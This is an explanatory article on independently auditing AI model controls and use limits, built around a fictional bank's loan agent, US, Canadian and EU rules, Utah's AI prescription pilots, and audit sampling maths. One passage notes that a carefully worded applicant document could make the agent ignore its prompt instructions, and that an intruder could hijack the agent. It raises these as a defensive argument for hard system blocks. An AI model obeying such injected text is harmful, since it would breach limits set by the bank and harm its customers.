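# Independent audit of AI controls and of the limits set on model use

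## Model risk, controls and the auditor's question

An audit of AI controls is an independent examination of the safeguards an organisation relies on when it uses AI models. The auditor asks whether the safeguards are well designed and work in practice, and whether staff use the models within the set limits. Banks have the longest experience of this work because they used statistical models to grant credit and value investments well before the present wave of AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are newer to it.

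### Two sources of model risk

A model turns input data into an estimate, a ranking or some other result that people act on. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or that people use wrongly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes both sources of risk in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its version of US guidance from 2011. A model may contain errors in its theory, data or computer code, among other places, that make its outputs inaccurate. People may also apply a sound model where it does not belong, for instance to a new product or to a market that has changed since the model's development.

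An arrest in Britain illustrates both a fault in a model and its misuse. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles from where he lived, after facial recognition software had matched him to the suspect, and held him for nearly ten hours. His solicitor, Iain Gould (2026), writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the technology gives more false matches for Asian men and for younger people. He also says officers treated the match as decisive, although official guidance allows it only as an investigative lead. Gould is acting for Choudhury against the police, so this is one side's account, but Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* supports his account of the guidance. It also reports that UK police run about 25,000 such searches a month against about 19 million mugshots. At that volume, even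 a low rate of false matches gives officers many wrong names.

The two sources need different remedies. A more accurate algorithm would reduce false matches but would do little about officers who treat a match as proof. It might encourage them, since people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right.

Bank regulators define model risk mainly in terms of harm to the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text, defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) uses a similar definition in its *Guideline E-23* (2025). Neither definition fits Choudhury's case well, because the person harmed was a stranger to the organisation that ran the search. For AI in general, model risk has to include harm to outsiders.

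### Controls, remaining risk and limits on use

A control is a rule, check, person or mechanism meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, defines the term even more broadly in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024), as any action that anyone takes to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. By this definition, a large company has thousands of controls, and no auditor could test them all.

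The most important controls are those relied on. A control is relied on when management accepted a remaining risk because the control works. Financial auditors narrow their work in much the same way. Under *AS 2201*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of US listed companies, the auditor tests the controls that bear on the conclusion and may skip redundant ones.

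Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. Management compares the residual risk with the amount of risk it is willing to bear, and then accepts it, adds controls or gives up that use of the model. But the estimate of residual risk assumes that the controls work, so a company that trusts a broken control has accepted more risk than it knows. The auditor asks whether the company's trust in its controls is justified.

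OSFI expects banks to set the intensity of oversight mainly by a model's inherent risk, and to use residual risk for reporting to senior management. This is sensible, because a bank that could get lighter oversight by pointing to its controls would have a reason to overrate them.

A limit on model use sets what a model may be used for, who may use it, on which cases, how much, and with how much autonomy. The FDIC lists such limits among the tools for managing the risk that remains even after skilled modelling and thorough testing. According to Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong*, police in Orlando, Florida, have a written policy that a face match may be treated only as a lead, not as a positive identification or probable cause for arrest.

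A written limit on model use does not ensure that people follow it. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law* describes a *Washington Post* review of 23 US police departments. In 15 of them, officers had used face matches to make arrests without independent evidence, although official policy in most cases prohibited relying on the match alone. The departments with such policies apparently lacked controls strong enough to enforce them.

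### Design and operation

Auditors separately assess the design effectiveness and operating effectiveness of each control they test. The design is effective if the control would reduce the risk to the accepted level when working as described. The operation is effective if the control worked as described throughout the period under examination.

A police force might require officers to find independent evidence before they arrest someone the software has matched. This control is well designed, because a few questions about where Choudhury lived and where he had been that day would probably have cleared him. But if officers skip the step, the control fails in operation, and an auditor who read only the rulebook would not find out.

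A control can also fail when people follow it correctly. In a Florida case that Right on Crime describes, officers put a man named Burgess in a photo line-up after a facial recognition search, and a hotel employee identified him. The state attorney eventually dropped the case. Such a line-up can be a weak check however carefully officers follow procedure, because the software has picked out a face for its likeness to the suspect and the witness then judges the same likeness. To fix this, the police would need a different kind of evidence.

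A deviation is a tested case in which a control did not work as described. The PCAOB accepts that a control with some deviations can still be effective. How many cases to test and how many deviations to tolerate are sampling questions.

Controls can be weak even when no harm has occurred. Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a weakness depends on whether the controls could reasonably fail to catch an error and on how large the error might be, not on whether an error has happened. The FDIC warns that people who use models may think the risk is low simply because results have been favourable. This mistake is especially easy to make in lending, because in a good year most borrowers repay whether or not anyone checked their applications.

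### Audit, validation, evaluation, certification and examination

Auditors judge what they find against criteria, the written standards for how things should be. The IIA calls a gap between the criteria and the actual condition a finding. Several other kinds of scrutiny resemble audit, and organisations sometimes offer one in place of another.

| Activity | Who does it | Main evidence | Who receives the result |
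|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Experts, on the staff or hired, who neither built the model nor use it | The model's theory, data and code; its outputs set against actual outcomes | Model owners, risk staff, senior management |
| Model evaluation | The developer, a customer or an outside laboratory | The model's behaviour on tests | Whoever ordered the tests; sometimes the public |
| Internal audit | A unit inside the organisation, independent of those who build, use and control models | Policies, records of use and validation, interviews, repeated checks | The board and senior management |
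| Outside assurance, including certification | An external practitioner or certification body | Evidence on whether the organisation meets stated criteria | The organisation, and outsiders who rely on the opinion or certificate |
| Government examination | An official of the supervising agency | Records and interviews obtained under legal powers | The agency, and the firm's management and board |

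People easily confuse validation with audit, since both involve independent experts looking for faults. A validator tests the model, while an internal auditor tests the process around it, including whether the validators were competent, free to report bad news and finished on time, and whether anyone restricted the model when the validators found a weakness. The FDIC does not want internal audit to repeat the validators' work. It also says that audit staff who do carry out validation should not help assess the overall framework, because they would be judging their own work.

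*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, verification and auditing of frontier developers by their purpose. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used for training. An audit may draw on both, but it systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and ends in a statement that others can rely on. A laboratory that evaluates a model may find that it refuses every dangerous request in a test set, and still not know whether the company protects the model from theft or whether its employees use a version without the same safeguards.

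Certification gives outsiders a simpler answer, that an organisation met a named standard within a stated scope. Its value depends on the standard and on whether the scope covers the use that concerns the reader. A government examiner can obtain records that a private auditor would have to negotiate for, and the agency can act on what it learns. But supervisors do not always hold firms to fixed criteria. Under the 2026 US guidance, they do not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they still can for unlawful or unsafe practice.

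### The three lines

Most large organisations describe this division of labour with the Three Lines Model, which the IIA revised in July 2026 and now publishes among its *Statements of Position*. Managers and staff who use models form the first line; they own the risk and run the daily controls. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line; they advise and monitor the managers and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance on everyone else's work and takes no part in managing the risk. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that internal audit reports to the board so that it can raise problems without undue influence.

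Internal auditors can be independent in this sense and still work with other teams. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) encourages them to share information with risk and compliance staff, and the IIA's professional standards require the head of audit to consider relying on the work of other assurance providers.

The boundary between managers and specialists is less clear than the model suggests. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the new wording would let almost any function into the second line. His best example is information security, which designs and runs controls but also uses its expertise to challenge others. AI teams are likely to have the same problem. The engineers who build the filter on a model's outputs are often best able to say whether it works, but an auditor who takes their word has no independent evidence. Which line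 a team is assigned to matters less to an auditor than whether its members are reporting on their own work.

### A loan agent

As a worked example, a fictional bank uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as giving answers, to handle applications for small business loans. The agent runs on a general-purpose model from a frontier developer. It reads the applicant's accounts and bank statements, asks for missing documents, and either approves the loan or passes the case to a loan officer. The bank limits the kinds of business and loan the agent may handle, the size of loan it may approve, the total it may lend, and what it may decide without a person.

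The agent carries both sources of model risk, which are faults in the model and misuse. It might mistake a seasonal business's quiet winter for a sign that the business is failing, which would be a fault in the model. A branch might misuse it by giving it applications from property developers, for whom the bank never tested it. Using the agent outside its limits in this way would be a breach if nobody had approved it, or an exception if there were recorded approval for a fixed time. A loan officer who reviews the agent's decision and reverses it has made an override, and may have been right to do so.

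In this bank, the lending department is the first line, the risk staff who validate the agent and watch its limits are the second, and internal audit is the third. The bank accepted the remaining risk largely because it relies on its payment system to block any loan above the agent's limit and on loan officers to review doubtful cases. If the bank is American, the 2026 guidance offers little help with these controls, because the Federal Reserve excluded generative and agentic AI as novel and fast-changing and told banks to work out suitable controls through their own risk management. From May 2027, a Canadian bank will be subject to OSFI's guideline, which covers AI.

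People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about who should audit such a system and against what criteria. One view is that internal auditors should examine the whole risk process, including how the bank chose its limits, and report to the board. Another is that an external practitioner should test the bank against published criteria, so that customers and investors do not have to take the bank's word. Brundage and colleagues argue for technical audits of the frontier developers themselves, by independent experts with deep and secure access to non-public information. The Federal Reserve's new guidance is closest to a fourth view, that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that an examiner's judgement works better than a fixed standard.

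## How limits on a model's use are set, monitored and changed

An organisation usually limits a model's use because someone has found a weakness in the model or because the organisation does not want to bear a particular loss. Staff write down the limit, someone with authority approves it, and software or supervisors enforce it until somebody changes it. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, the limit may rest on a bad estimate, or staff may be unable to tell when they have crossed it.

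### What limits bound

Limits fall into six kinds according to what they bound. Those for the fictional bank's loan agent might look like this:

| What the limit bounds | Limit on the loan agent | How the bank could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Small business loans only | Connect the agent to no other application system |
| Population and input range | Shops, restaurants and trades with at least two years of accounts; no property developers | Check the business code and the dates of the accounts before the agent starts |
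| Size and volume | No loan above $50,000; no more than 2,000 approvals a year | Block larger payments; count approvals and stop at the cap |
| Reliance on the output | A loan officer may not decide a doubtful case on the agent's summary alone | Require the officer to record which documents they read |
| Autonomy and permissions | The agent may request documents and approve loans, but may not set interest rates or edit customer records | Withhold access to those systems |
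| Duration of approval | Twelve months | Let the agent's access expire unless someone renews it |

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. A payment system can enforce a loan limit to the dollar. A limit on reliance is harder to enforce because it concerns how much weight a person gives the model's output. When a model's accuracy is uncertain, the FDIC suggests putting less emphasis on its output, or using it only alongside other models or methods. The police rules on face matches also limit reliance, and some officers ignored them.

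In November 2026 the OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for AI. (The agency calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order.) One component covers a system's defined purpose and permitted use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before it deploys a system and again after a material change:

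- the tasks the system was built for, and those it was not
- the people and the software allowed to call on it
- the information and systems open to it
- the steps it can take by itself
- the conditions under which a person may need to review its work or the bank may need to suspend it.

Software belongs on the list because one program can give tasks to another. The loan agent might one day receive applications from a customer's own AI agent, which could send hundreds in an hour. Most of the list concerns access and action, so it suits agents well. It includes neither a volume cap nor an expiry date, so a bank that wants either must add it. The whole component is optional because the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

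The OCC would restrict autonomy more tightly as the possible consequences grow, however simple the technology is. For example, it says a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of an AI system sets its intended purpose, which covers the use, context and conditions described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An organisation that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer" under the Act) must follow those instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or rights. A deployer that changes a system's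 intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the loan agent would probably count as high-risk if it assessed sole traders in the EU. A bank that built the agent itself would probably be both provider and deployer, and would have to follow a purpose it had written. Under the 2024 text, these duties applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so an auditor should confirm which date applies before using the duties as criteria.

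### From a weakness to an approved limit

The 2011 US guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, closely ties limits on a model's use to testing. The FDIC expects developers to try extreme inputs to find the boundaries within which a model works. Validators may also vary several inputs at once, because a model can work when each input changes alone but fail when several change together. If the model is inaccurate or unstable in some circumstances, management can modify it, rely on it less, limit its use or develop a new approach.

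If validators find significant deficiencies, the FDIC says the bank should forbid use of the model, or permit it only under "very tight constraints", until it has resolved them. The bank should reject a model whose deficiencies are too severe to fix. If it cannot validate a model before using it, perhaps for lack of data, it should record that fact, tell users and senior management, and compensate with other controls. The FDIC says this applies especially to new models and to existing models in new applications, and an AI agent built on a general-purpose model is often both.

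Suppose validators test the loan agent on past applications and find that it misjudges seasonal businesses with only one year of accounts. A hotel's empty January looks like a collapse in trade unless the accounts show that the previous January was empty too. The lending department proposes sending all seasonal businesses with short accounts to a loan officer. Risk staff object that the application form has no field for "seasonal", so neither the software nor the branch could apply the limit consistently. They suggest sending every applicant with less than two years of accounts to a loan officer instead. This refers more cases, some of them unnecessarily, but software can check the limit and an auditor can test it later.

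The FDIC calls this kind of questioning "effective challenge" and says it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers need to gain nothing from the model's approval, understand the model, and have enough standing to get it changed. Model users are useful critics, but they are less likely to question results that favour them. A lending department whose bonuses depend on volume may not mention that a limit is too loose, though it will probably contest one that is too tight.

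Challengers should also question whether limits that look cautious really are. The FDIC warns that an assumption that looks conservative may not be conservative in practice, and it wants banks to define and measure the conservatism they claim. For example, if the bank halved the agent's maximum loan, it would lose less on each bad loan. But the smallest loans may go mostly to new businesses, which the agent assesses least accurately, so the share of bad loans could rise.

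Someone must then approve the limit. Under the 2011 guidance, the board makes sure that model risk stays within its tolerance, and control staff have the authority to restrict model use and monitor limits on it. The approval should record the reason for the limit and the evidence behind it. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether the reason still holds, and people tend either to keep the limit indefinitely or to drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

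### The loan agent's yearly cap

The bank's board will tolerate losses of $600,000 a year from the agent's wrong approvals, meaning loans that the bank's own lending rules would have refused. Validators estimate that 2% of approvals are wrong and that the bank loses an average of $15,000 on each. (Some of these borrowers repay in full, and the average includes them.) Wrong approvals therefore cost 0.02 × $15,000 = $300 for every loan the agent approves, good ones included. The cap follows:

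600,000 / (0.02 × 15,000) = 2,000 approvals a year

The cap of 2,000 depends on the agent's other limits. If the bank doubled the maximum loan and the average loss doubled with it, the cap would fall to 1,000. The 2% holds only for the kinds of business in the validators' sample, so a branch that accepts property developers undermines the cap even if the count stays below 2,000. The calculation also counts only the bank's losses. A shopkeeper who takes on a loan they cannot repay is harmed too, and a bank that wants to limit that harm needs a lower tolerance or a separate limit.

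The least certain input is the error rate. Suppose the validators examined 400 approvals and judged eight of them wrong. That gives 2%, but a 95% confidence interval, the usual statistical range around such an estimate, runs from about 1% to 3.9%. The cap moves in inverse proportion:

| Share of approvals that are wrong | Cap that keeps expected loss at $600,000 | Expected loss at 2,000 approvals |
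|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | $300,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | $600,000 |
| 3% | 1,333 | $900,000 |
| 3.9% | 1,025 | $1,170,000 |

Which row to use depends on what the board meant by its tolerance. If it meant an average over many years, the best estimate is enough, because the expected loss is proportional to the error rate. If $600,000 is a ceiling for any single year, a cap of 2,000 is too high. Even with a true error rate of exactly 2%, chance alone would push the number of wrong approvals above 40 in nearly half of all years. A cap of about 1,550 would keep the loss within the ceiling in roughly 19 years out of 20.

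That last figure assumes that each wrong approval costs exactly $15,000 and that errors occur independently. The second assumption is doubtful for an AI agent. If the agent misreads one bank's statement format, it will make the same mistake for every customer of that bank, so errors will cluster. A cautious board would choose a figure below 1,550, but this calculation does not show how far below.

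The fictional bank treats its tolerance as an average and sets the cap at 2,000 approvals. It also needs a warning level that gives the risk committee six weeks to gather evidence and decide what to do before the cap is reached. The agent approves about 40 loans in an ordinary week and up to 60 in a busy one. Allowing for six busy weeks, the warning level is 2,000 − (6 × 60) = 1,640 approvals.

Staff cannot tell from a count of approvals that the agent has become less accurate. Suppose that after 1,000 approvals the developer updates the underlying model and the error rate doubles to 4%. The first 1,000 loans have used up $300,000 of the tolerance. Each further approval costs $600 on average, so the remaining $300,000 covers only 500 more. The bank reaches its tolerance at 1,500 approvals, before the warning at 1,640. To catch this, staff must also recheck a sample of approvals regularly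 and set a warning level for the error rate.

Waiting for borrowers to default is not enough, since that may take a year or more. For models with long forecast horizons, the FDIC expects banks to add "early warning" measures that start soon after a model goes into use. For the loan agent, a suitable measure would be the share of rechecked approvals that broke the lending rules.

### Recording and enforcing the limit

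Once the bank has approved the limits, it enters them in its model inventory, a central list of the models it uses. Under the FDIC's guidance, the inventory covers each model's purpose, actual or expected usage, restrictions on use, exceptions to policy, the people responsible, validation dates and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. Recording restrictions beside actual usage makes some breaches easy to spot. If the entry restricts the agent to small business loans and the usage figures include mortgages, a reader can see the problem without knowing about AI. Under the OCC's framework, the inventory may also link a system's boundaries to its owner, degree of autonomy and monitoring arrangements.

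Some limits exist only as instructions to staff or to the agent. An instruction in the agent's prompt, the text that tells it how to behave, is easy to change, but the agent may misread it, or a carefully worded document from an applicant may cause the agent to ignore it. A block in the payment system applies however the agent interprets its instructions. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework suggests that banks treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, meaning the ways an intruder could do damage. An intruder who takes over the loan agent can do less harm if the agent has no access to interest rates or customer records.

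Even a hard block can have gaps. An applicant who wants $90,000 could submit two applications for $45,000, and each would pass a $50,000 limit. To prevent this, the software has to add up loans to the same borrower, and preferably to companies with the same owner. The FDIC expects banks to prevent unapproved changes to model code and to log every change so that auditors can check it. The same controls should cover the limit stored in the payment system, because a technician could otherwise change it from 50,000 to 500,000 without touching the model.

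The 2011 guidance also addresses models that work well only for certain ranges of inputs or in certain market conditions. It says banks should monitor these models to see when the constraints are "approached or exceeded". When the loan agent's count of approvals reaches the warning level of 1,640, the risk committee starts its review while the agent keeps working. At 2,000, the software refuses further approvals and sends every application to a loan officer.

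The stop is realistic only if the loan officers can take over the agent's work. An extra 40 to 60 applications a week may be more than they can handle, and managers with a growing backlog will want to switch the agent back on. For more consequential or autonomous uses, the OCC's framework suggests that banks document and test how they would suspend a system and keep the business running without it. A bank that has never tried this does not know whether it could keep operating if it enforced its own cap.

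### Breaches, exceptions and overrides

Suppose a branch enters a property developer's application under the code for building trades, and the agent approves it. The approval breaches the limit, whether or not the developer repays. The bank needs to stop further cases, look for earlier ones and find out why the check let them through. The branch may have misused the code to win business, or it may have had to choose between two codes that overlap. If the codes overlap, the limit needs clearer wording, because disciplining the branch would not prevent the next breach.

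An exception to a limit begins with a request. After a flood, the bank might want the agent to handle emergency loans to businesses whose accounts are overdrawn. Risk staff could approve this for 60 days and no more than 100 loans, with a loan officer checking each one before payment. The 2011 guidance allows control staff to grant temporary exceptions to normal validation procedures if other controls, such as deadlines for the validation work and limits on use, restrict that power. That passage concerns validation, but the same conditions make sense for exceptions to limits. If the bank renews an exception every 60 days for two years, it has set a new limit without the evidence and challenge that a new limit needs.

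The FDIC treats overrides as a sign that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended in some respect. It expects banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track their results. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve results, the model probably needs revision. Overrides of the loan agent could also indicate a missing limit. If loan officers keep reversing approvals for restaurants, the bank could exclude restaurants from the loans the agent may decide while developers look for the fault.

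Override figures are hard to interpret in lending. When an officer reverses an agent's approval, the bank makes no loan and never learns whether the borrower would have repaid, so it cannot easily show that the officer was right. A very low override rate may mean that the agent is accurate or that officers have stopped checking its decisions.

### What US regulators kept in 2026

In SR 26-2, the shorter 2026 text, the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators kept the idea that a bank may limit a model's use but cut much of the detail on how to manage those limits.

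| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant deficiencies found in validation | No use, or very tight constraints until the bank resolves them | Validation clarifies appropriate use and whether corrective action may be warranted |
| Use before validation is complete | Record the gap, tell users and management, add other controls | Largely kept, with limits on use and closer monitoring as examples of controls |
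| Use beyond the original purpose | Verify that the extension is valid | Kept as advice to consider further analysis and review existing controls |
| Results outside performance thresholds | Adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model | Kept, in softer terms |
| Constraints approached or exceeded | Monitor for both | No equivalent in the monitoring section, which mentions regular assessment of limitations |
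| Authority to restrict use | Control staff should have it | No equivalent in the governance section; challengers should have enough influence to bring about change |
| Exceptions | Temporary, with deadlines and limits on use | Documentation can help banks track them |
| Overrides | Analyse the reasons and the results | No equivalent in the monitoring section |

The line on authority is probably the most serious loss for limits on use. A risk officer who sees the loan agent approaching its cap can warn the lending department, but if the bank's policy does not let the officer restrict the agent, the department can keep using it. Influence may be enough in a bank where managers listen to risk staff, but it is hard to test in advance. An auditor can read a written power to restrict use and check whether anyone has exercised it.

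Banks can keep the procedures they built for the 2011 guidance, and many may do so. A bank that starts with the 2026 text must decide for itself who can stop a model and when. That text excludes generative and agentic AI, for which the OCC's framework restores some of the missing detail. The framework mentions the circumstances for human review or suspension, thresholds and escalation, and reports to management on control exceptions and incidents.

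### Loosening a limit in Utah

Limits also change because an organisation gains confidence in a model. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, physician review has three stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

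- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes to the patient.
- In a second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, physicians review a sample every week.

The other limits stay fixed. The system serves only adults in Utah, offers only topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. The company says the system can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, runs for twelve months and relaxes the state's rules only for the services in the company's proposal. Any change to the proposal needs the written agreement of all the parties, so Nolla cannot add oral medicines on its own,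 even if the first months go well.

The move from the first stage to the second is large. The OCC's framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors and can intervene. Nolla's physicians start in the loop, but from the second stage on they may see a mistake only after the patient has the prescription, and perhaps after the patient has used the drug. This may be acceptable for a skin cream, which a patient can usually stop using, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug that can do serious harm in a day.

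A patient count is also a weak reason to loosen a limit unless a performance test goes with it. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions and 20 of the next 500. Some of these disagreements would be differences of preference and others might be errors. Even if physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. An auditor would want the safety protocol attached to the contract to include an error rate that delays the next stage and another that sends the pilot back to the previous one.

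Utah's earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, is more careful in that it counts renewals separately for each class of drug. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's article, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class, after which reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class means that a long run of easy renewals for one condition doesn't reduce the checks on drugs for another. A percentage sample also grows with the number of prescriptions, while a fixed weekly number would cover a shrinking share.

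The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant such permission alone and must work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. But in April 2026, about three months after the renewals pilot began, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter recommending suspension. Nolla says it worked with the medical board before launching the acne pilot. Doctors who object at that stage can still change the limits before any patient depends on them.

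The bank could raise or lower the loan agent's cap on better evidence than a count. Suppose that after a year, risk staff recheck a random 1,600 of the agent's approvals and find 32 wrong. The estimated error rate is still 2%, but the 95% interval has narrowed to between 1.4% and 2.8%. A board that wanted the cap to be safe even if the true rate were at the top of that range could now allow about 1,430 approvals, up from 1,025. If the staff had found 60 wrong, the estimate would be 3.75%, and the existing cap of 2,000 would have to come down to about 1,070. The bank should agree on this rule before it sees the results, because a lending department that has just had a profitable year will have arguments for keeping the higher cap.

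## How auditors test the design and the operation of a control

The loan agent's cap, which the bank derived from its loss tolerance and an estimated error rate, limits losses only if the controls around the agent work. An auditor first tests the design of each control the cap depends on, then its operation. Most of the method comes from financial auditing. The PCAOB sets it out in AS 2201, its standard on internal control, and AS 2315, a standard on sampling that dates from 1983. Much of the method applies to AI, but some of its shortcuts do not.

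### Testing the design

One of the fictional bank's controls is the loan officers' review of doubtful cases. The auditor starts by stating the risk precisely enough to test, such as "The agent approves a loan that the lending rules would refuse, and the bank pays it out before anyone notices." "Model error" would be too vague, because it doesn't identify a particular failure or the point at which it becomes too late to stop.

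The auditor then does a walkthrough, which means tracing one real case through the system. The PCAOB expects auditors to use the same documents and software as the staff, and to ask people at each important step what they think the procedure requires. Here the auditor might follow a café's application for $40,000 from the online form to the payment. The auditor should also ask officers about other kinds of cases, such as an application with a missing bank statement.

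Suppose the auditor learns that the agent gives each application a confidence score and refers anything below 70 out of 100 to an officer. This would catch some of the difficult applications, but if the agent misreads a bank statement and still gives the application a high score, no officer sees the case. This is a deficiency in design, because the control would miss its objective even if everyone followed it perfectly. The bank could have ordinary software compare the deposits on the statement with the turnover the agent reports, or send a random share of the approvals that score 70 or more to officers before payment.

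The people who perform the control also need the authority and competence to do it. A control is weak in design as well as in operation if the officer has four minutes for each file, or needs a manager's permission to refuse a loan that the agent recommends.

Next the auditor looks for ways around the control. An AI agent may answer the same question differently on different days, so an applicant might get a bad application approved by resubmitting it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of approval and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%. The bank therefore needs a check for repeat applications, which it may never have needed when officers read every file and remembered them.

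The last step is to find out who can switch the control off. The auditor asks for the list of people who can change the threshold of 70, the log of past changes, and the name of whoever reviews that log. If a lending manager with a backlog can lower the threshold to 50, the control depends on that manager's restraint. Sampling does not help much here, so the auditor has to compare the access list with people's jobs.

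According to the PCAOB, a walkthrough that combines questions, observation and documents is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. If the design fails, the auditor has little reason to test the control's operation, because a check that cannot catch the error is of no use to the bank even with perfect compliance.

### Testing the operation

Before testing the operation, the auditor defines the period and the population, meaning every case in which the control should have worked. For the loan agent, the population is every approval in the year, including emergency loans under an exception and loans made while the system ran on a backup. The auditor should take the list from the bank's payment records, because any approvals the agent failed to record will be missing from its own log. The PCAOB likewise notes that auditors cannot find items omitted from an account by sampling the recorded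 ones.

The sample should span the whole period, because the way people use a model can change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week before mid-October 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations on the consumer app for its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. An auditor who tested election safeguards only in early October would have missed the day when far more people depended on them.

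The PCAOB ranks four ways of gathering evidence, from weakest to strongest:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks loan officers how they review a referred case.
- Observation: the auditor watches them do it.
- Inspection: the auditor reads the records of past reviews, including which documents the officer opened and when.
- Re-performance: the auditor repeats the review from the original documents and compares the result.

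Inquiry, or asking staff about a control, is never enough on its own to conclude that the control works. Observation is better, but people take more care when an auditor is watching. Inspecting records covers the days when no auditor was present, but an officer may have ticked a box without doing the check. Re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the check, can show that the officer reached the wrong answer. It works best if the auditor has not seen the agent's summary, which could mislead the auditor in the same way as the officer.

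How much evidence the auditor needs depends on how likely the control is to fail and how much damage would follow. The PCAOB wants auditors to vary the timing and type of tests from year to year, so that staff cannot predict them. If records for a selected case are missing and there is no other way to test it, the auditor ordinarily counts the case as a deviation, so that an officer cannot improve the results by discarding the worst files.

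### How many cases to test

Suppose the control fails in a proportion p of all cases. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so that any higher rate would probably have shown itself:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A sample of 59 items with no deviations supports a claim that the deviation rate is no more than 5%. The PCAOB gives nearly the same example, with 60 items. It suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests also support the conclusion.

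If the sample contains k deviations, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. The sample has to grow quickly to absorb even one deviation:

| Highest rate the auditor will tolerate | Cases needed with no deviations | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
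| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

The last row shows why sampling alone cannot establish that a very rare failure is rare enough. A 5% rate of missing signatures on invoices may be tolerable, but a 5% failure rate would be far too high for a safeguard against seriously dangerous outputs on a system that answers millions of requests.

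The table applies to a sample size chosen in advance. An auditor who plans to test 59 cases, finds one deviation and then tests 34 more, hoping to find no others, has given the control a second chance to pass. If the true deviation rate is 5%, the control now passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That is a modest increase for one extension, but an auditor who keeps extending the sample until the results look acceptable can pass almost any control. The audit plan should include the rule for extending the sample.

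Population size hardly affects how many cases an auditor needs to test, unless the population is small. To rule out 40 or more wrong approvals among 2,000, an auditor needs to test about 143 cases and find no wrong approvals. Ruling out the same 2% rate in an unlimited population takes 149.

### The loan agent's sample

In accounting, a payment can deviate from a control, for example by lacking a recorded approval, and still be proper. For the loan agent, the control being tested is the agent's check that each application meets the bank's lending rules, so each deviation is a wrong approval. The auditor repeats this check on a random sample of the year's 2,000 approvals.

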